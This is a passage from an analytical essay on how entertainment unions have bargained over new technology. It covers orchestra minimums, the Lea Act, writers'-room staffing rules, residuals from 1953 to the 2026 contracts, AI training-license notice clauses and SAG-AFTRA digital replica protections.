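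Local 802 disputed that the extra players were unneeded. It argued mainly that a live orchestra sounds better than a synthesizer and responds to the singers, and that audiences pay Broadway prices for a live performance. The producers answered that composers and directors should decide how many musicians a score needs.

The union's argument raises the question of why producers would cut musicians whom audiences wanted to hear. One possible answer is that people buy tickets before they hear the orchestra, and few of them count the players. A producer who cuts the orchestra keeps all the savings, while any damage to Broadway's reputation for live music falls partly on other theaters. A minimum stops producers from undercutting one another in this way. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown how large the effect is. The 2008 Broadway revival of *South Pacific* used its 30-piece orchestra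 as a selling point, so at least some audiences evidently cared, but a producer who can sell tickets that way doesn't need a minimum to keep the musicians.

### The Lea Act and the radio stations

Congress took the employers' side of this argument in 1946, when it passed the Lea Act. Leiter traces the law to a dispute over Interlochen, a music camp in Michigan. In 1942 Petrillo stopped a radio network from broadcasting the camp's student orchestra because he wanted professionals on the air. The act made it a crime to use threats or other pressure to make a radio station hire more people than it needed, pay for work that nobody did, or pay extra for using records. The penalty was up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $1,000.

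Petrillo decided to test the law in his own city. In May 1946 he demanded that WAAF, a small Chicago station with three musicians, hire three more. When the station refused, he called its musicians out on strike and picketed it. A federal judge dismissed the charges, partly because he thought no one could tell in advance how many employees a station "needed". The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to three in *United States v. Petrillo* in June 1947 and sent the case back for trial. The same judge acquitted Petrillo in January 1948 because the prosecutors had not proved he knew the station had no need for the extra musicians.

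Petrillo stayed out of prison, but the Lea Act remained in force until 1980, and any union officer who demanded a quota risked prosecution. It is hard to say how much work musicians lost to the act itself, because stations had been replacing them with records for years and the union's earlier quota plan had already lapsed.

The rules for other employers were much looser. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 barred unions from forcing employers to pay for services that nobody performed, but the Supreme Court read this ban narrowly in *NLRB v. Gamble Enterprises* (1953). A theater in Akron, Ohio, booked touring bands, and the AFM's local branch wanted it to hire local members to play as well, though the theater had no use for them. The Court ruled that the demand was legal because the musicians were offering to do real work, and the theater was free to refuse. So a union may bargain for an orchestra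 that a producer thinks is too big, provided the orchestra plays, but it would be much harder to defend a demand for walkers, who are paid without playing.

### Writers' rooms

Television writers won a similar rule in 2023. A writers' room is the group that plans a series and writes its scripts under a showrunner, the head writer who also runs the production. Streaming services had begun hiring smaller rooms for shorter periods, often before deciding to make the series, and leaving the showrunner to finish the scripts almost alone. The Writers Guild of America wanted a minimum number of writers that rose with the length of the season. The studios rejected this proposal at first, and it became one of the main issues in that year's strike.

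The union had asked for one writer per episode for the first six episodes and another for every two episodes after that, up to 12 writers. It settled for much lower numbers, which include the showrunner.

| Episodes in the season | Writers the union asked for | Writers the 2023 contract requires |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 5 |
| 20 | 12 | 6 |

The 2023 contract also required companies to keep two writers besides the showrunner on many series during production, so that junior writers could learn how shows are made. The 2026 contract keeps these rules and extends the second one, according to the Writers Guild of America. For new seasons whose writers' rooms start in 2027 or later, the requirement will also cover pay television and high-budget streaming series whose rooms overlap with production by up to three weeks. The change presumably stops companies from avoiding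 the requirement by keeping the room open for a few days after filming begins.

The contract has separate rules on AI, but the staffing minimum does not depend on them. A studio that used software to draft a ten-episode series in a week would still have to pay five writers. The minimum does not affect how many series studios make, though, and the union blames an industry contraction for the job losses that have strained its health fund.

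Studios can also reduce the number of writers by ordering fewer episodes. A seventh episode can be expensive because it raises the minimum from three writers to five. The minimum does not apply if one writer writes the entire series. Few writers can do that now, but good drafting software would make it easier, and a studio could then save four salaries on a ten-episode season.

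## Payment for reuse, from reruns to AI training

A staffing minimum helps writers only while the job lasts. Residuals pay them afterward, when a company shows or sells the work again. A union that bargains for residuals lets employers use a new medium freely but asks for payment to the people who made the work each time it is used. Hollywood's writers' and actors' unions have bargained this way since the 1950s, for reruns, cable, cassettes, downloads and streaming. Companies can now also use old scripts and performances to train AI, and neither union's 2026 contract with the studios sets a payment for that use.

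### Fixed sums and percentages

Some residuals are a percentage of revenue. When a studio licenses a film to a streaming service for $2.5 million, the credited writers share 1.2% of the fee, or $30,000, according to the WGA's *Residuals Survival Guide* (2025). Other residuals are fixed sums. A network that repeated a half-hour comedy in prime time in 2025 owed the writer $13,781, however many people watched.

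Fixed and percentage residuals affect employers differently. Suppose a company could earn R by showing an old episode again. If it owes a fixed residual F, it gains only when R is greater than F, so a high fixed residual can discourage reuse, much as a levy can. If it owes a percentage r, it keeps (1 − r)R, so the residual alone never turns a profitable rerun into a loss.

Producers have often complained about residuals. In 1986 they said that high residuals had priced some shows out of syndication, the sale of reruns to individual stations, and the actors agreed to change the formula, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Actors and Producers Reach Tentative Pact* (1986). In 2026 the studios wanted to replace writers' fixed residual for episodes licensed to foreign broadcast television with 1.2% of the revenue. The writers accepted a compromise for streaming dramas in their contract, WGA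 (2026). The residual now rises or falls with the foreign revenue, so a half-hour episode that earns $140,981 abroad brings its writer half of what it used to.

Residuals have probably lasted because both sides can accept them. The employer pays most of the money after it has a finished product to sell, and the union doesn't have to stop anyone from using a machine. The payments also go to people who did the work, which spares the union the kind of revolt that Petrillo's levy fund provoked. But they don't help a writer who loses a job because a channel fills its evenings with reruns, and of the people who worked on a script, only writers with a final screen credit receive them.

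### A Netflix episode under the 2026 contract

For a drama made for a big subscription service, the yearly residual is

base × subscriber factor × percentage for that year

The base for a one-hour episode written in the first year of the 2026 contract is $30,398. The subscriber factor depends on the size of the service. Netflix is in the top tier for both regions, so its factor is 1.5 for the United States and Canada and 0.95 for the rest of the world. The writer's original fee covers the first 90 days of streaming. The residuals after that are as follows, rounded to the nearest dollar.

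| Year of streaming | Percentage | Domestic | Foreign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | $20,519 | $12,995 | $33,514 |
| 2 | 40% | $18,239 | $11,551 | $29,790 |
| 3 | 35% | $15,959 | $10,107 | $26,066 |
| Three years | 120% | $54,716 | $34,654 | $89,370 |

The three-year total matches the figure in the Writers Guild of America's summary of the contract. The percentage keeps falling until the thirteenth year, when it reaches 1.5% and the episode would earn its writer about $1,100. The rate then stays at 1.5% for as long as the service keeps the episode available. The writer receives more than half of the money from the first twelve years in the first three.

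The same script written for HBO Max would earn $36,478 over three years, because the service is smaller and pays a percentage of license fees abroad instead of a fixed sum. But within one service, a hit and a flop earn the same basic residual. In 2023 the unions won bonuses meant to pay more for hits.

### Films on television, 1960

Television writers won their first residuals in 1953 after a 13-week strike, according to WGA East's *History of WGA Contract Negotiations and Gains*. These payments covered up to five reruns of programs made for television. By the end of the decade the studios were selling their old cinema films to the networks, and the actors and writers received nothing from those sales.

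The writers struck in January 1960 and the actors in March. The Screen Actors Guild (SAG), led by Ronald Reagan, wanted 2% of the revenue from television sales of films made after 1948, according to Snopes. The studios made it known that they had 135 unreleased films to see them through a strike. Their chief representative, Spyros Skouras of 20th Century-Fox, wept as he told the actors that residuals would bankrupt the studios, according to LAist's *How the SAG Strike of 1960 Foreshadowed Hollywood's Current Battle*.

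The actors settled in April. They gave up any claim to residuals on films made before 1960, and the studios agreed to pay residuals on later ones. The studios also paid a lump sum toward a pension and health plan. SAG-AFTRA puts the sum at $2.25 million, and National Geographic puts it at $2.65 million. The writers stayed on strike for two more months and won 1.2% of the license fee when a film went to television.

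Many actors thought Reagan had conceded too much, and the loss was permanent for anyone whose best work dated from the 1950s. Actors with long careers ahead of them did much better. The writers' rate has also kept its value. It is still 1.2% of the fee for a film licensed to broadcast television, so the payment has grown whenever broadcasters have paid more for films.

### Home video and the meaning of "gross"

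Union members usually cite home video as a warning. In 1980 only 2% of American households had a videocassette recorder, and a film on cassette cost $50 to $90, according to CAFE's history column *The Video Future Is So Huge*. *New California Gold Rush* (Osofsky and Schneiderman, 1981) reported that SAG and AFTRA, then separate unions, demanded 12% of the gross from pay television, cable, cassettes and discs. After striking from July to October, they got 4.5%, according to CAFE, and for cassettes and discs this applied only after 100,000 copies had been sold. In 1986 the Los Angeles Times gave the cassette rate as 3.6%, so accounts of the early terms differ somewhat.

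The amount on which residuals were calculated mattered more than the rate. In 1980 many producers had a separate distributor make and sell their cassettes, and received a royalty averaging about 20% of the distributor's receipts. The two sides therefore calculated the actors' residual on 20% of the total gross, according to Backstage's *Current SAG-AFTRA Battle has Roots in 1980 Strike*. The studios later distributed most of their own videos and kept all the receipts, but they still paid residuals on only 20% of those receipts.

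By 2008 home video brought in about 56% of producers' revenue, according to a labor lawyer whom Backstage quoted anonymously. A DVD sold to shops for $16, and the actors' rate was by then 5.4%. Because the rate applied to only a fifth of the price, the whole cast received about 17 cents per DVD instead of 86 cents. William Schallert, SAG's president during the strike, told Backstage that the actors "got a very bad deal" and had gone into the talks without a good formula of their own.

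But the writers had started with a better formula, so ignorance of the market can't explain the whole loss. They struck for four months in 1973, when hardly anyone owned a videocassette recorder, and won 1.2% of the distributor's gross on cassettes, according to WGA East. Once cassettes were selling well, the studios read the clause differently and paid much less. The dispute went to arbitration, and the writers struck over it in 1985. The directors had already accepted the studios' version, many writers opposed the strike, and it collapsed after two weeks. The union settled for 0.3%, a quarter of the rate it thought it had won in 1973.

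The actors tried to correct their own formula in 1986. Americans had bought $1.5 billion worth of cassettes the year before, so the value of the market was no longer in doubt. The unions asked for 3.6% of the distributor's gross but accepted $3 million and a higher percentage of the producer's gross, 4.5% on the first million dollars and 5.4% after that. The producer's gross was a fifth of the distributor's, so the 5.4% rate equaled about 1.1% of the distributor's gross, less than a third of what they had asked for. Backstage reports that the actors' rate had not changed since 1980, which overlooks this increase, though the percentage did still apply to the smaller producer's gross.

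Some negotiators thought the complaints were overdone. John McGuire, who took part in the 1980 talks for SAG, pointed to substantial gains in residuals for broadcast television, then a much larger market. A longtime SAG member told Backstage that actors had earned hundreds of millions of dollars from DVDs, and that the union had wanted other things more in later contracts.

### The strike over the internet, 2007–08

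By 2007 writers were determined not to repeat the experience. The studios said it was too early to know what digital distribution would earn and proposed the home video formula for it, according to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *For Hollywood Writers, a Heavily Negotiated Business Contract*. The WGA wanted coverage of programs made for the internet, better residuals for existing films and shows shown there, and access to the companies' contracts. Its members struck for 100 days, while the networks relied on stockpiled scripts, reruns and reality shows. The WGA's *How the Web Was Won* compares the studios' last offer before the strike with the final contract. The table's percentages are of the distributor's gross.

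| Use | Offer, November 2007 | Contract, February 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| New television episodes, streamed with advertising | Free for six weeks, then 0.24% | Free for 17 or 24 days, then 3% of a set minimum; 2% for network prime-time shows from the third year |
| Films, streamed with advertising | Nothing | 1.2% |
| Downloads that customers buy | 0.3% to 0.36% | 0.65% to 0.7% |
| Downloads that customers rent | 1.2% | 1.2% |
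| Programs made for the internet | Only dramas based on covered shows | All, though the contract's terms do not apply to the cheapest ones if non-professionals write them |

The studios arrived at their 0.24% offer by applying a 1.2% rate to the producer's gross, which they again set at a fifth of the total. The writers avoided that reduction for streaming. They did less well on purchased downloads than the table suggests, because the studios still pay the old DVD rate on the first 50,000 sales of a film or 100,000 of a television program, and the higher rates apply only after that.

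Coverage of internet programs was worth far more than any of the percentages. Little original drama appeared online in 2008, but by 2021 nearly half of the WGA's television employment was on streaming series. Without the 2008 clause, the union would have had to organize much of that work from scratch.

The 1.2% rate for rentals, which the writers won without a strike, also became valuable. The studios agreed to it in 2001 for films rented over the internet, including by subscription, when that business barely existed. It now applies when a studio licenses a cinema film to a streaming service. The screenwriter John August published the residuals that the writers of *Aladdin* earned in one quarter of 2020. Two-thirds of the $331,086 total came from subscription streaming and about 3% from home video. The bad video formula cost writers a great deal during the DVD years, but much less after viewers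 moved to streaming.

### Streaming bonuses

The writers first won minimum pay for big-budget subscription series in 2014 and have raised the residuals in every contract since 2017. The following figures are for a one-hour Netflix episode, calculated with the formulas in the union's residuals guide and in WGA East's *High-Budget SVOD Residuals*, and are not adjusted for inflation.

| When the episode was written | Residuals over three years |
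|---|---|
| 2017 contract | $49,369 |
| 2020 contract, last two years | $72,067 |
| 2023 contract, from October 2023 | $87,546 |
| 2026 contract, first year | $89,370 |
| 2026 contract, last year | $93,895 |

Much of the 2023 increase in residuals came from payments for foreign viewing. Until then, a global streaming service paid 35% of the domestic residual for all foreign viewing, even if most of its subscribers lived outside North America. The 2023 contract based the foreign payment on the number of foreign subscribers, which raised it by 76% for the largest services, according to WGA (2023).

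Both unions also wanted their members to earn more from successful shows. The writers asked for a residual tied to viewing, and the actors first asked for a share of the services' revenue, but both got bonuses instead. A series qualifies if its domestic "views" in the first 90 days equal at least 20% of the service's domestic subscribers. Views are the total hours watched divided by the running time, so two people who each watch half a season count as one view. Under the 2023 contract, the writers of a qualifying show received an extra 50% of the year's residual. The 2026 contract raises that to 75% for shows released from January 2027. For the Netflix episode above, the bonus would be $25,135, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*.

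In 2023, the actors won a 75% bonus and a studio payment into a fund that shares some of the money with performers on other streaming shows. That payment was 25% of the show's residuals and rises to 35% under the 2026 contract, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Under the new contract, producers also can't count the bonus as already included in an actor's salary.

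The bonus is a crude measure of success. A show that reaches 19% earns no bonus, and one that gains viewers slowly may miss the deadline. The threshold also rises with the number of subscribers, so a series needs 16 million views on a service with 80 million domestic subscribers but 2 million on a service with 10 million. Writers may have trouble checking whether a show narrowly missed the threshold. The companies give the WGA viewing data, but the union can share only aggregate figures, according to The Ankler. An outside auditor can settle disputes over which shows qualify.

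### How long early terms last

Ed Asner, who became president of SAG in 1981, concluded from home video that a union must get the formula right at the start because it will be stuck with it. The DVD rates support his conclusion. Forty years after their two-week strike, writers still receive 1.5% of the first million dollars of a studio's accountable video receipts and 1.8% of the rest.

Other early formulas were replaced much sooner. In 1960 the writers gave up fixed payments for television reruns in return for a 4% royalty, but by 1966 they had gone back to fixed payments. In 1981, when cable was new, they accepted 1.2% for reruns on basic cable, and this rose to 2% in 1988 after a 22-week strike. Their streaming residuals have risen by 81% in nine years. But in home video the writers started with a good formula, which the studios reduced after the market had grown.

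Early terms do not always bind a union for decades. The studios defended the video formula hardest once it was saving them a lot of money, and the unions never made it their main demand for long enough to change it. The unions could improve streaming rates more easily because streaming was becoming their members' main source of work, so members were willing to fight over it. Waiting for the video market to mature would not have solved the problem either, since the actors lost in 1986 even though everyone knew by then what cassettes were worth.

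Early terms do tend to bind work that already exists, and unions have much more trouble reopening those terms than winning better ones for future work. Actors in films from the 1950s never recovered their residuals. A streaming episode stays permanently in the subscriber tier that applied when it was written, even if the service triples in size. *Stranger Things*, which Netflix first licensed under the 2014 contract, stayed on that contract's formula even for seasons filmed years later. That formula gives the service a full year of free use instead of 90 days and includes no separate payment for foreign viewing.

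### Scripts and performances as training data

Residuals are harder to apply to AI training than to reruns because training uses existing work without showing it to anyone. A rerun has a title, a date and a list of credits, but a model learns from thousands of scripts at once, and there is no agreed way to measure how much each script contributed to what the model later writes. The company can also keep using what the model learned without returning to the original scripts, so no later event triggers a second payment.

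The obvious substitute is a share of the fee when a studio sells a training license. In a hypothetical deal, a studio licenses 10,000 scripts for $100 million and pays writers the usual 1.2%. The writers receive $1.2 million, or $120 a script. A percentage designed for the sale of one film would probably bring individual writers very little from the sale of a whole library. A useful residual for training would need a much higher rate or a fixed minimum for each script.

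The 2026 contracts contain neither. Under the WGA's clause, a company must notify the union in writing if it licenses scripts to train a generative AI system, and must meet to discuss the license if the union asks. SAG-AFTRA's clause sets the same requirements for performances, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Both clauses apply only if the company is paid for the license, the buyer is not affiliated with it, and the system is commercially available to the public. The WGA's clause also requires that the training be "for the purpose of creating new outputs".

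Those conditions leave out several likely uses.

| What happens to the old work | Must the studio notify the union under these clauses? |
|---|---|
| The studio sells a license to an unrelated company for a public AI service | Yes |
| The studio trains its own model | No |
| The studio licenses the work to a sister company | No |
| An outside firm trains a private model for the studio's use | No |
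| The studio licenses the work for nothing | No |
| An AI company copies the work without a license | No |

The gap for a studio's own models may be the most serious. If a studio trains a model on its scripts to cut writing costs, there is no license fee for the union to claim a share of, as there would be if the studio sold the scripts to an AI company. The studio's writers also have more to lose. The WGA can still raise the subject at meetings on AI, which it may request at least twice a year, and it keeps its general legal right to ask for information it needs to enforce the contract.

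Even when the clauses apply, they give the unions little power. A studio has to give notice if it "grants" a license, so it can apparently sign first and tell the union later, and neither clause sets a deadline for the notice. The parties must discuss payment, "if any", under confidentiality agreements that could keep members from learning the price. Neither union can veto the license, and neither clause sets out what happens if the talks fail. This duty to discuss is weaker than the duty to bargain that the actors won for the use of synthetic performers. The employment law firm Jackson Lewis fairly describes the WGA's approach as one of transparency and notice.

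The WGA's summary for members makes the clause sound broader than it is. It mentions licenses for scripts "or the produced projects based on those scripts", while the contract refers only to "literary material covered by this Agreement". If a studio licensed finished films to train a video generator, it might argue that it had not licensed any literary material. The union would answer that a film contains its script. According to the summary, the contract's wording prevails.

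In 2026 the writers gave priority to their health fund, which was in trouble. They accepted a four-year contract to get the contributions it needed, according to WGA East. SAG made a similar choice about DVDs. By not setting a price for AI training now, both unions have also avoided being held to a bad one. But if early terms bind existing work most tightly, the delay is risky, because studios could license decades of scripts and performances before the contracts expire in 2030.

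Advertisers have again agreed to more than the studios. The 2025 commercials contracts are the union's first to restrict the use of performers' work to train generative AI, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Board Approves Commercials Contracts*. Advertisers have less to give up, since few old commercials have much value as a library.

### Record labels and dubbing actors

Music companies have already made the kind of sale that the Hollywood clauses were written for, but musicians' unions have gained little from it so far. The AFM's lawsuit against Universal and Warner over their AI licenses relies on a recording agreement that was written without AI in mind. If the union wins, old contract wording will have helped musicians, as the 2001 rental clause helped screenwriters.

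Star singers are in a stronger position than session players. They usually have their own royalty contracts, and a music service may want permission to use their names and voices, which a license for the recordings alone might not cover.

In early 2026 many dubbing actors in Germany tried to prevent Netflix from training AI on their recordings by refusing to work under contracts that would allow it. They had some of the leverage that Petrillo's musicians had in 1942. A streaming service needs German voices for a foreign series by its release date, and German audiences are used to hearing the same actor speak for a particular Hollywood star. But the service can recast a part or release a show with subtitles, and recordings from earlier jobs already exist. It is unclear whether the refusals have changed the terms.

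### Who owns the work

Copyright makes all these claims harder. Under American law, a studio that hires a writer or actor normally owns the result as a "work made for hire" and is legally its author. Unless a contract says otherwise, the studio can license the work for training without asking anyone. If an AI company copies the work without permission, the copyright claim belongs to the studio, which can sue, settle and keep the money, or become the AI company's customer instead. A novelist who has kept the copyright in a book can at least refuse a license or bring a claim.

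In 1960, as now, writers and actors did not own the films they made, but they won residuals because the studios needed them for the next film. The studios still need them, so a strike in 2030 could in principle win payment for training on old scripts. But the studios could keep selling training licenses during the strike, and a model trained on old scripts might reduce their need for new ones. The unions would also have to use bargaining power that could otherwise go toward pay or health insurance.

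Writers have bargained once before for something close to ownership. Since 1953 their television contracts have given the creators of original material "separated rights", which WGA East calls a form of contractual copyright. The studio owns the script, but the writer keeps certain rights in the story and is paid when the studio makes a sequel. The 2026 contract gives writers no separated right over AI training, which would let them refuse a license or set a price for it.

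## Digital replicas of performers

Unlike screenwriters with their old scripts, actors can refuse to let producers use their faces and voices. Since the 2023 strike, SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract has required producers to get an actor's consent to scan the actor for a digital replica, and for most uses of it. If the actor agrees, the producer usually owes about what the same work would have cost in person.

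This arrangement makes a replica resemble a hired performance. A studio that wants a particular star's face can't buy it from anyone else, so the star can turn down a replica job as she would turn down a part. If she accepts, her fee offsets most of what the studio would have saved on her pay. Background actors can refuse too, but audiences don't recognize them, so the studio can ask someone else. Consent also doesn't protect an actor who loses a part to somebody else's replica.

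### What counts as a replica

The contract distinguishes replicas mainly by whether they result from a performer's employment. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) defines an employment-based digital replica as one that a producer makes in connection with the performer's work on a film or series. The 2023 definition also required the performer's physical participation, typically a scan.

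A production uses an independently created digital replica to portray a character without employing the performer in that role. An actor might own such a replica and license it, or a studio might build one of a dead star from old films. Background actors have their own category, with lower minimum pay.

The employer legally owns an employment-based replica, as it owns the rest of the footage. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, compares the arrangement to the rules for film clips. A studio owns the clip but must get the actor's consent and pay the actor before using it in another film.

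### Scanning and the 2023 strike

Streaming pay and AI were the two main issues when the actors struck on July 14, 2023. The day before, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told reporters that the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use the scans forever in any project, without further consent or pay. The AMPTP called this false. It said its proposal allowed a studio to use a background actor's replica only in the film the actor was hired for, and that any other use would need consent and a separate payment.

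The two accounts may have differed over when an actor would give consent. A background actor who signs a broad release on the first morning has consented in a sense, but without knowing which later films might use the replica. The final contract requires consent to use a background actor's replica in another film "at time of use, not initial employment". If the AMPTP described its offer accurately, the strike changed the rules on reuse less than the union's account suggested.

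Replicas were still in dispute in the last week of the strike, when the trade press reported that the studios wanted to use scans of dead performers without asking their estates. The studios dropped this demand. Under the contract, consent that an actor gave while alive continues after death unless the actor limited it. A studio that needs new consent must get it from the actor's representative, or from the union if it can't find a representative.

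The contract that ended the 118-day strike requires producers to give 48 hours' notice before a scan, or notice at the time of hiring if that is later. The actor has to sign or initial the consent separately, and it must include a "reasonably specific description" of how the producer intends to use the replica. The producer generally has to ask for consent again when it is ready to use the replica in another film. It can ask at the initial hiring only if it identifies and describes the other film, and the actor either also works on that film or has died by the time production starts.

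Background actors won one protection that does not depend on their consent. The contract requires producers to employ background actors on union terms up to a set number, and producers can't use replicas to reach that number. The union also negotiated a higher number for the western states, matching the East, and expected the change to add 10,700 days of covered background work a year. This part of the deal works like an orchestra minimum on Broadway. Producers can still fill the rest of a crowd scene digitally, and the replica rules exempt "tiling", in which an editor copies footage of a small crowd to make a large one.

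### What a producer owes

Suppose an actor working under the 2023 contract earns $2,000 a day and works three days on a film. The producer scans her on a fourth day, then uses the replica in scenes that would have taken her four more days to film.

| Work | Pay |
|---|---|
| Three days of acting | $6,000 |
| Scan on a separate day | $2,000 |
| Replica scenes, equal to four days | $8,000 |
| Total | $16,000 |

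If she had acted in all the scenes herself, she would have earned $14,000 for seven days' work. The replica therefore costs the producer $2,000 more in pay, or nothing extra if the producer scans her on one of her three acting days. The producer also owes residuals for the replica's work if she would have earned them in person, so her residuals can reflect all seven days, up to the usual caps.

The producer may still benefit from using the replica, because the actor may be busy elsewhere and four days on a set also require a crew, a location and perhaps a hotel. Avoiding those expenses can save far more than her fee, so the rule protects her income better than it protects the jobs of the people who would have worked with her.

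The producer decides how many days the scenes would have taken. It must estimate in good faith using objective criteria, but an estimate of two days instead of four would save it $4,000. The actor would have trouble disproving a low estimate because the scenes were never on a shooting schedule.

The producer owes no extra pay if it uses the replica in a scene that the actor also performed in person, or if the actor's guaranteed salary would have covered the additional days. It also owes nothing extra to actors on Schedule F, the part of the contract for people who earn a large flat fee. The threshold for a cinema film was $65,000 and rose to $80,000 during the 2023 contract. The producer still needs these actors' consent, and their agents can ask for more money.

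### Video games

Performers who supply the voices and movements of video game characters began their own strike on July 26, 2024, against companies including Activision, Electronic Arts, Take-Two, Insomniac and the game operations of Disney and Warner Bros. The companies said when it began that they had already agreed to 24 of the union's 25 proposals, including big raises. The dispute over AI kept the performers on strike for nearly eleven months.

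Replicas can do more of a performer's job in games than in films. A game character may need thousands of short lines, and a company with a good voice model can generate new ones for years after the recording session. Motion performers worried that companies would treat their work as mere data, because players see a monster or a soldier and can't recognize the performer. SAG-AFTRA told members in a letter during the strike that the companies wanted to use past performances, and anything they could find outside the contract, without the new protections. It also accused them of wanting to keep using replicas during a future strike.

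The union suspended the strike on June 11, 2025, after reaching a deal that required consent and disclosure for replicas. During a strike, performers can also suspend their consent to generating new material. The contract immediately raised minimum pay by 15.17% and runs until October 31, 2028. Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the performer's pay, according to *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

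A digital replica can take work from other performers even when the person copied, or their family, has agreed to it. In May 2025, near the end of the strike, the game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who talked to players in an AI copy of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the previous year, and his family had approved. But SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board against Llama Productions, one of the struck companies, alleging that it had replaced union work without bargaining. Other actors had been imitating Jones's Vader in games for years, and the estate could license his voice without their consent.

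### Commercials

Advertisers agreed to replica terms in 2025 without a strike. Their contract also requires 48 hours' notice, a reasonably specific description of the intended use and written consent. The lawyers Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues explain that a producer needs further consent to use the replica outside that description. The producer also needs consent to show the performer nude or to change the performer's hair color, mouth movements or voice, unless the original agreement already allows it.

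Replicas cost more in commercials than in films. The producer owes at least 1.5 times the session fee for each commercial in which the replica does work that the performer would otherwise have done in person, plus the usual fees for showing the commercial or keeping it in reserve. Crabtree-Ireland said the deal puts "rules and a price tag" on replicas. The price is high enough to discourage some uses. An advertiser who only wants to save the cost of a studio day would lose money by using a replica, but one who needs a new version overnight might gladly pay the premium.

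Johnston and colleagues note that advertising producers can still use visual effects, computer graphics and motion capture for their traditional purposes without following these rules, even if the software now contains AI. That exemption is hard to avoid granting, since nearly all editing software will soon contain AI, but the two sides may disagree over which purposes are traditional.

### The 2026 changes in film and television

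By 2026, a studio could make a convincing replica of an actor from footage it had shot for the film, without scanning the actor. The 2023 definition of an employment-based replica did not clearly cover this, because it referred to the performer's physical participation. The definition of an independently created replica did not fit either if the studio had hired the actor for the same role. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the new contract treats such a replica as employment-based, so the actor gets the same protections. The same rule applies to background actors.

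The contract also settled what "scripted" means. Producers don't need further consent for digital changes that leave a performance substantially as the actor performed or recorded it, or as it was "scripted". Suppose an actor plays a police officer who turns down a bribe, and the studio rewrites the scene after filming so that the officer takes it. Under the old wording, the studio could have argued that the altered scene was "scripted" because it followed the new script. Now the word refers only to a script that the actor received by the last day of performing the scene.

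The rules for independently created replicas became more generous to performers. The 2023 contract required consent and contributions to the benefit plans but left the fee to individual bargaining. The 2026 contract sets a minimum fee at the day performer's rate and adds residuals where a human in the part would have earned them. But the agents' summary does not tie the minimum to the number of days the part would have taken, so a replica in a leading role might have the same minimum as one in a single scene. Famous actors will presumably negotiate more, but an actor with little work might sell a replica's entire performance for a day's pay.

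The rules on dubbing changed the most. Studios could previously use a replica to make an actor appear to speak another language without the actor's consent. They will need that consent for productions that begin principal photography on or after July 1, 2027, but can apparently continue to dub earlier productions this way without it. Only the actor on screen has the right to refuse. If an American star agrees to speak German by replica, the German actor who usually dubs that star loses the work and has no say under this contract.

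In its 2024 bulletin, the union admitted that the contract had no rules on storing replica files and referred members to state privacy laws. The 2026 contract requires producers to let only people with a legitimate business need access these files, and to make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized copying. Producers also can't use fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the production, except in security systems such as door locks.

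A producer that transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for the actor's protections unless the new owner accepts the same duties in writing, including arbitration, and the union approves the new owner's finances. The union has 21 days to respond and can't withhold approval unreasonably. In 2024 the union told members that the obligations would follow the replica if a company went bankrupt, but an actor might have had trouble collecting from an obscure buyer. The new rule makes sellers careful about choosing buyers, because they may have to pay for a buyer's violations.

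### Keeping replicas out of strikes

Of the rules in the agents' summary, the most important for future bargaining is that a producer may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work.

Until then, the union's position was less secure. In a 2024 bulletin, it explained that a studio could not get new consent during a strike, because consenting would count as struck work. But if an actor had consented before the strike, the studio could keep using the replica to the extent the actor had agreed. The union assured members that this would not prevent a strong strike. Two years later it bargained for a ban, so evidently either it had become less confident or the technology had made the risk more serious.

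In the bargaining model, replicas that can work through a strike improve the studios' outside option. In a hypothetical case where replicas earn the studios an extra $6 million a week during a strike, the actors' share of an evenly split settlement falls by $3 million a week. This loss occurs even if the actors never strike, because both sides negotiate with a strike in mind. The real effect would depend on how much work a studio could finish with replicas during a strike.

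During a strike, a stock of replicas could be more useful to an employer than the records that companies stockpiled in 1942, because a studio could write new scenes for a replica, while the records could not include songs written later. The 2023 rules limited this danger by requiring a specific description of each use, but a studio expecting a strike could have described a whole season's scripts in the spring and asked its cast to sign.

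Individual actors would have had little reason to refuse the use of their replicas during a strike. One actor's consent would hardly weaken the strike, while refusing might lose the actor a part. The musicians who recorded around the clock before the 1948 ban were in the same position. An actor whose replica was still in use might even have been paid while colleagues picketed. A ban in the contract takes the decision away from individuals, who would otherwise have to risk their own work to protect the union's leverage. Video game performers can suspend consent during a strike, but a nervous performer might hesitate to do so. The film and television rule binds the producer whether or not the actor objects.

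The ban still leaves studios several things they can do.

- They can make changes that need no consent, such as cleaning up sound, altering costumes or adjusting dialogue in scenes already shot.
- They can use replicas in satire, docudramas and other works where the First Amendment would protect an independently created replica, since the contract requires no consent for those uses.
- They can dub productions that began filming before July 2027.
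- They can probably use replicas during another union's strike, if the actors' own contract is still in force and obliges them to work.
- They can release finished films, shoot with performers outside the union's reach, or use AI-generated people who resemble nobody in particular.

The first of these could cause a dispute if a strike begins when a scene is half-finished. The studio might use a replica to complete the scene and argue that the result remains substantially "as scripted". The union would reply that a scene the actor never finished is a new performance. The 2026 definition of "scripted" helps the union by ruling out later scripts, but it does not settle how much of a scene an actor must have performed before the rest counts as an alteration.

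Enforcement might also be slow, because the duty to arbitrate ordinarily lapses when the contract expires on June 30, 2030, just as the actors become free to strike. The ban probably survives expiration, since otherwise it would almost never apply. But the union might have to go to court or the National Labor Relations Board to enforce it while a studio finished its film.

The ban keeps studios from adding replica performances to the material they can draw on during a strike, and it will become more valuable as replicas get better. It does not make a strike stronger than it was before replicas existed. In 2023 the studios had large libraries, completed shows and productions abroad to draw on, and they will have these again in 2030.

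### Objections to the consent rules

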